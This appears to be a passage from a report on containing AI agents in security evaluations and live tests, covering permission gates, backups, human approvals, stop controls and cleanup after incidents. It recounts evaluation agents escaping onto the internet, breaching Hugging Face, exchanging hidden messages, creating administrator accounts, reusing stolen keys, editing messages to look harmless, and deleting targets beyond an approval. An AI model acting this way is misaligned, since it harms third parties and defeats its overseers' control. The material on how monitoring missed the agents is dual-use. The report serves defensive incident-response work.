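Reducing the cost of the harm is more practical. If good backups and delayed deletion cut the cost of a bad outcome from $2 million to $500,000, the live stage is worthwhile as long as the chance of harm stays below about 10%.

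Putting a price on harm also obscures who suffers it. The hospital gets most of the benefit of the test, while a patient whose cancer appointment disappears may be harmed permanently. The hospital should therefore first rule out any test that could cancel or move a real appointment, and use the calculation only to choose among the remaining tests.

### Keeping a live test small

The hospital can add invented patients to the live system and give the agent an account that can see and change only their records. The agent then tests the real software and settings, and reminders for these patients go to a phone the hospital owns. If the agent finds a way to read a real patient's record, it should stop and report the weakness, because one record is enough to prove it.

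A separate program should enforce these limits. Noumi and colleagues place one between the model and its tools, where it decides whether each proposed action runs and caps what each tool may use per call and per session. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends that such controls block a list of destructive commands. Such a list catches obvious mistakes, but it probably would not have stopped the PocketOS agent, which sent the cloud provider a valid request, or the model that cleared the developer's database by running tests. A list of permitted actions is safer because it also blocks actions nobody thought to forbid.

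Rate limits protect against overload, but not against a single request that deletes everything. They have to apply to the agents' combined traffic, because eight sub-agents each allowed ten requests a second can together send 80. The operator can start with a low limit and raise it while someone monitors the system's response times.

For that, the hospital needs backups that the agent can't reach. IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) advises isolating them, and the credentials that protect them should not work from anywhere the agent might get to. Staff should restore one backup before the test to find out whether the backup works and how long restoring it takes.

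Restoring a backup also discards every change made since the backup. If staff make 300 changes an hour and the backup is eight hours old, the hospital loses 2,400 changes unless it has recorded them elsewhere. It should therefore make a fresh backup just before the test. It should also compare the records before and after the test, because if the agent alters a record and nobody notices for a month, a hospital that keeps backups for two weeks no longer has a correct copy.

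A person should approve any action that cannot be undone before the agent takes it. In Sophos's trial, for example, the agent got stuck and proposed renting a powerful cloud computer to crack a scrambled password it had obtained. It went ahead only after a person agreed. The approver had to consider the cost and whether the password should leave the network.

An approval should cover only the action and target it names. During internal use at OpenAI, a person authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking and ran a destructive clean-up on them, which may have destroyed unsaved work. The program that enforces the limits could have prevented this by comparing each target with the approved names.

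That program should also decide when to ask for confirmation, because models sometimes fail to ask. In OpenAI's test of whether a model gets the user's confirmation, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions and 0.93 for general cases.

People get worse at judging an agent's requests as the number of requests grows. Suppose, hypothetically, that a reviewer catches 95% of dangerous requests when judging ten requests a day, but 50% when judging 300. If the agent makes three dangerous requests, the reviewer has an 86% chance of catching all three at ten requests a day and about a 13% chance at 300.

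The agent may also repeat a request that someone has refused. Noumi and colleagues calculate that an agent working in one long session could start to lose its earliest records in under seven phases of work, because the model can hold only a limited amount of text at once. The enforcing program should therefore store refusals and apply them automatically.

A second model can screen requests before they reach a person. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked from the Hugging Face incident. Because such a reviewer can miss some dangerous actions, the hospital should use it to stop actions but still send every irreversible action to a person. The hospital can keep those requests rare by removing any permissions the agent doesn't need for the test.

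## Stopping a run and removing what it leaves behind

Network limits, restricted credentials and human approvals sometimes fail. Somebody then has to notice, stop the run and find whatever the agent has left in other systems. Before the run starts, the approver should know who will do this and how quickly they can act.

### What an hour of delay allows

Agents can do a lot in a short time. Hugging Face recovered records of 17,613 agent actions from the July intrusion. noze dates the first to 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last to 14:14 on 13 July, just under 108 hours later. The agents averaged about 163 actions an hour, or one every 22 seconds. On 11 July, the busiest day, they took 7,677 actions, about 320 an hour.

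At the average rate, the agents would have taken about 82 more actions if a team took 30 minutes to stop them after an alert, and 163 if it took an hour. On the busiest day, the figures would have been 160 and 320. Spending five minutes reading the alert that day would have allowed about 27 more actions.

The attack's actual rates were probably higher, because these include only the actions Hugging Face could recover. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack, so most tests would have lower rates than these.

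The number of actions is also a poor guide to the damage, which depends on when the delay falls. On 11 July, a Hugging Face worker first disclosed its files at 04:38, and production credentials were on the agents' message board 26 minutes later. A 30-minute response would have come four minutes too late to prevent this. The agents ran their first command on a worker at 16:07. A one-hour response to that command would have stopped them at 17:07, before OpenAI records commands running on several workers (17:58) and before the agents obtained the credential for administering several clusters (22:43).

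Delay in stopping a run increases the potential damage because the agent can use each new credential to look for others. Responders usually can't tell from an alert whether the agent will spend the next hour on a few failed scans or obtain an administrator's key.

### Noticing took longer than stopping

| Case | Activity began | Someone raised the alarm | Runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first compromise of the package store | 26 June | 27 June, then 5 July | Tests resumed on 7 July after repairs |
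| OpenAI, after the store's repair | 8 July | 19 July, 12:03 UTC | From 17:37 UTC that day, with new launches fully blocked by 20 July |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | Within about an hour of the alert |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April | 23 July | All cyber evaluations stopped on 23 July |

Except in the first case, most of the delay came before anyone raised the alarm, so a faster response would have saved little time. OpenAI's agents regained internet access eleven and a half days before the 19 July alert, and responders began stopping the runs five and a half hours after it. AISI took about an hour to contain an incident that had started three days earlier.

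The five and a half hours at OpenAI still mattered because the agents used them to read the company's stored secrets, take over a host and create a new administrator account. A one-hour response could have prevented all three. At 17:34, three minutes before responders began stopping the runs, an agent solved an assigned task. The alert concerned unusual requests to identity services, and OpenAI only later connected it to ExploitGym. If each run has its own credential, responders can tell much sooner which run to stop.

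AISI's alert came from general security monitoring, which detected data leaving through an anonymity network. An agent that had contacted the same people over an ordinary connection might have gone undetected for longer. AISI is now adding real-time monitoring that covers each evaluation and can block actions outside the test scope.

An operator can't count on victims to report a break-in. Anthropic received no alert about the break-ins, and searched its old transcripts because OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own two days earlier. By then the break-ins were up to three months old, and the two victims Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed them.

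Even a victim with good detection may respond late. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security systems produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their priority or connected them in time. The attack's busiest day was a Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

A victim can only shut the agents out of its own systems. Hugging Face cut off their network access on 13 July, but it didn't know who was running them and couldn't have stopped them even if it had known. Over the next six days, agents at OpenAI turned back to OpenAI's own network.

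### Who could stop the run

On 27 June, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged scans for open connections inside the research environment. Responders traced the scans to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that its agents were also using the package store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

OpenAI doesn't explain that advice. A plausible reason is that offensive agents normally run scans, so the evaluation seemed to account for the alert. But tracing an action to a run doesn't show that anyone authorised it. Comparing the action with the test scope is more useful. OpenAI had not meant the agents to communicate or to use the package store as a route through the network.

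The agents had become administrators of the package store the evening before that alert. On 5 July, responders recognised a serious compromise but treated it as a fault in the store, which they repaired and rebuilt. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the incident still didn't see the importance of the agents' message board, although responders had come across it on 27 June. Tests resumed although nobody had dealt with the agents' tendency to look for ways out.

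OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Its account of the June decision has had little outside scrutiny. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

The AISI team running the evaluation began reading the agent's activity within minutes of the alert and soon found malicious code proposed to a real software project. AISI then ended every run, isolated the machines and disabled internal access to its most capable models. Anthropic acted on less evidence. It stopped all its cyber evaluations when it found transcripts in which Claude may have reached the internet, and confirmed the three incidents the next day.

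Anthropic's threshold is better for most evaluations because stopping a run costs little. The median run on AISI's Zero Energy range cost $168. If a serious incident would cost $2 million, as in the invented hospital example, losing that run is worthwhile when the chance that the alert is real exceeds about 1 in 12,000. Staff time and delays raise this break-even probability, and pausing a large training run costs far more, but the person on call for an ordinary evaluation should be able to stop it without asking anyone.

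Restarting a run should be harder than stopping one. At the payroll company, the on-call engineer could stop a run alone, but a restart would need approval from someone who isn't waiting for the results. That person should ask what the agent did and why it was able to do it, as well as whether the broken software now works.

The stop control has to work from outside the agent's environment. It should cut the network connection, revoke the run's credentials and freeze the virtual machine so that investigators can examine it. Ending only the model's session can leave commands the agent has already started still running. The control also has to cover runs waiting to start, since OpenAI took until 20 July to block new ExploitGym launches completely. Someone should test the control on a harmless run before the real one.

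### OpenAI's response targets

After the incident, OpenAI set a goal of notifying security and research staff within 30 minutes when its monitoring of models' written reasoning finds something concerning. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. If the teams can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

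A response that only just met both targets would take an hour, in which an agent could take about 320 actions at Hugging Face's busiest rate. That would still be much faster than the response on 19 July.

The more important change is that responders must now pause a run when they are uncertain about it. On 27 June they confirmed that the activity was real and let it continue. Under the new rule, that alert would have required them to stop the run.

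These are company commitments, and some of the tools they depend on are unfinished. OpenAI is still building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page, and another to halt every run of a particular kind at once. It also says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI improved that monitoring after studying this incident, so the claim, even if true, is weak evidence of how the monitoring would handle an unfamiliar incident. METR's test of the monitoring system, published in October 2026, found gaps in it, and OpenAI has widened its coverage since the version tested, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

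### Access that outlives the agent

Stopping an agent prevents it from making new decisions but doesn't close the accounts it opened, revoke the keys it copied or stop the programs it installed on other machines. At Hugging Face, for example, a program the agents left on the compromised workers regularly collected new instructions from a public dataset. Stopping the agent that installed the program would not have removed it, and another agent could have supplied the next instructions.

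Files left behind by one run can give a later run the same access. The agents that stole the signing key for OpenAI's package store on 13 July left the encrypted key in a part of the store's cache that anyone in the environment could read without logging in. That part of the cache also held the material needed to decrypt the key and code for forging tokens.

On 19 July, agents in a separate evaluation found these files. They ran on a different internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model but with different later training. The agents decrypted the key and made a new administrator token, which the store accepted. They didn't need to repeat the original attack or communicate with the agents that had carried it out.

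Stopping every agent from the first evaluation on 13 July would not have prevented this. Deleting the files from the cache would have blocked this route, but the first agents had also copied the key to an outside site. The reliable fix was to replace the signing key and make the store reject every token signed with the old one, which works wherever copies of the old key are.

The model can also keep running after its evaluation stops. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all workloads involving the family of research models behind the attack. It later found another version from that family, which was receiving little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. To withdraw a model, an operator therefore needs a list of every copy and every model derived from it.

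### What to remove

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs containers. They disabled 311 repositories in the package store that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. One of these accounts existed for about eight hours before responders deleted it, more than seven hours after they began stopping the runs.

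| What stays behind | How it can cause harm later | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Anyone who has the password can log in | Compare the accounts with a list made before the run and delete the additions |
| Credentials and signing keys | They work until their owner revokes them | Revoke everything the agent could read and replace any exposed signing key |
| Scheduled jobs and other programs | They keep running without the agent | Check every machine and service the agent controlled, or rebuild it |
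| Altered images and packages | Another workload may install them weeks later | Check their digests against an approved list and clear the caches |
| Stored data and messages | Later agents may find keys or instructions | Keep one copy as evidence where no agent can read it, then delete the rest |
| Copies held by third parties | The owner can't delete them | Ask the holder to delete them and revoke any credentials they contain |

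Responders should first cut the agent's network routes, then save the evidence, replace the keys, and finally remove the accounts and programs. If they delete an administrator account while the agent still has a working signing key, the agent can make another account.

A search of the systems won't show what agents have already deleted or edited. At 17:11 on 19 July, agents removed pods and storage volumes they had created earlier that day. In AISI's most serious case, after someone challenged the agent's public messages, the agent edited them to look harmless. Responders therefore need logs kept on a system the agents couldn't change.

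Even good logs can be hard to interpret, so it is safer to revoke every credential the compromised systems could read than only those investigators can prove the agents took. noze reports that a simple search of Hugging Face's logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the agents had encoded what they sent.

Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the attack, and says this took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, which refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator handling attack code from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and this also kept the stolen credentials in-house. An operator should choose and test such a model before an incident.

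Copies outside the organisation are the hardest to remove. In SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a threat-intelligence company reports that its software automatically listed 544 objects in two public repositories that agents had used for storage during an attack, and retrieved 510 of them. These included the agents' tools and largely intact stolen files. The agents had uploaded everything in less than nine hours. Deleting the repositories could not remove the company's copies or any that less scrupulous visitors had made.

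### When to rebuild

Cleaning a system means removing the changes that responders find. Rebuilding means replacing the system with one made from trusted files, which also removes the changes nobody found.

If responders have an independent 99% chance of finding each of 22 unauthorised administrator accounts, they will miss at least one about 20% of the time (1 − 0.99²² ≈ 0.20). An agent that still has the password to a missed account can use it to create more accounts. In practice, one search may find all the accounts, or one mistake may hide several, so the risk could be much lower or higher.

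The Hacker News' *One Missed Threat Per Week* (2026) reports a security vendor's evidence that cleaning an infected machine can fail. The vendor scanned the memory of machines behind 82,000 alerts and found 2,600 active infections. Existing security software had already marked 51% of the infected machines as "mitigated". A closed alert is therefore poor proof that a machine is safe, but the 51% isn't the rate at which cleaning fails, because it leaves out the machines that the software cleaned successfully.

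Rebuilding is the safer choice once an agent has had root on a machine or administrative control of a service, since the agent could have changed the tools and records responders would use to check for tampering. Cleaning may be enough if the agent had only an ordinary account and separate logs cover everything it did. OpenAI reinstalled the worker machines it knew the agents had compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster, along with its database and storage. According to the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure.

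The Cloud Security Alliance lists immutable infrastructure among the measures that worked in the response to a four-day breach by AI agents. With immutable infrastructure, staff always replace a running machine with a new one built from approved files rather than repair or update it, so rebuilding is already routine for them.

A rebuilt system can still be compromised. If the saved image dates from after the compromise, it may contain the agent's changes. If the new system accepts the old credentials, stolen ones will still work. And if agents can still contact the new system, they may find a different flaw in it, as they did after OpenAI rebuilt its package store in July.

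After every evaluation run, the payroll company can delete the agent's virtual machine and the invented target, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. Rebuilding the live file store after every penetration test would be too disruptive, so the company would have to clean up the test's ordinary leftovers instead. It should rebuild the store if the agent gained administrative control and the company can't account for everything that happened afterwards.

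### Telling the people affected

The agent's operator often knows about an intrusion before the victim does, and the victim won't know to revoke a stolen credential until it learns of the theft. In the most serious of Anthropic's April incidents, Claude extracted credentials from a real company's systems. Those credentials could have remained usable for about three months, unless the company happened to replace them for another reason.

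Anthropic identified the incidents on Friday 24 July and notified the three organisations the following Monday. Given what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face over a weekend, that is a long time to leave stolen credentials active. If Anthropic knew which credentials were involved, it would have been better to send a short warning on the Friday and the details later.

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had seen the same outside storage account and the address of OpenAI's package store. These matches showed that the two companies were investigating the same attack. A notice to a victim should therefore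 include exact times, addresses and account names, and identify the stolen credentials without repeating them in full.

A run may affect people other than the system's owner. AISI told GitHub what its agents had done, worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there, and helped notify the users the agents had contacted. Hugging Face informed the police and advised all its users to replace their access tokens. If an agent has read personal data, the law may set a deadline for reporting it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the organisation responsible for the data normally has to tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach.

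The payroll company should collect the emergency contacts for its cloud provider, bank and software suppliers before the run. It should store these contacts and the plan for stopping the agent somewhere staff can still reach after they shut down the affected systems.
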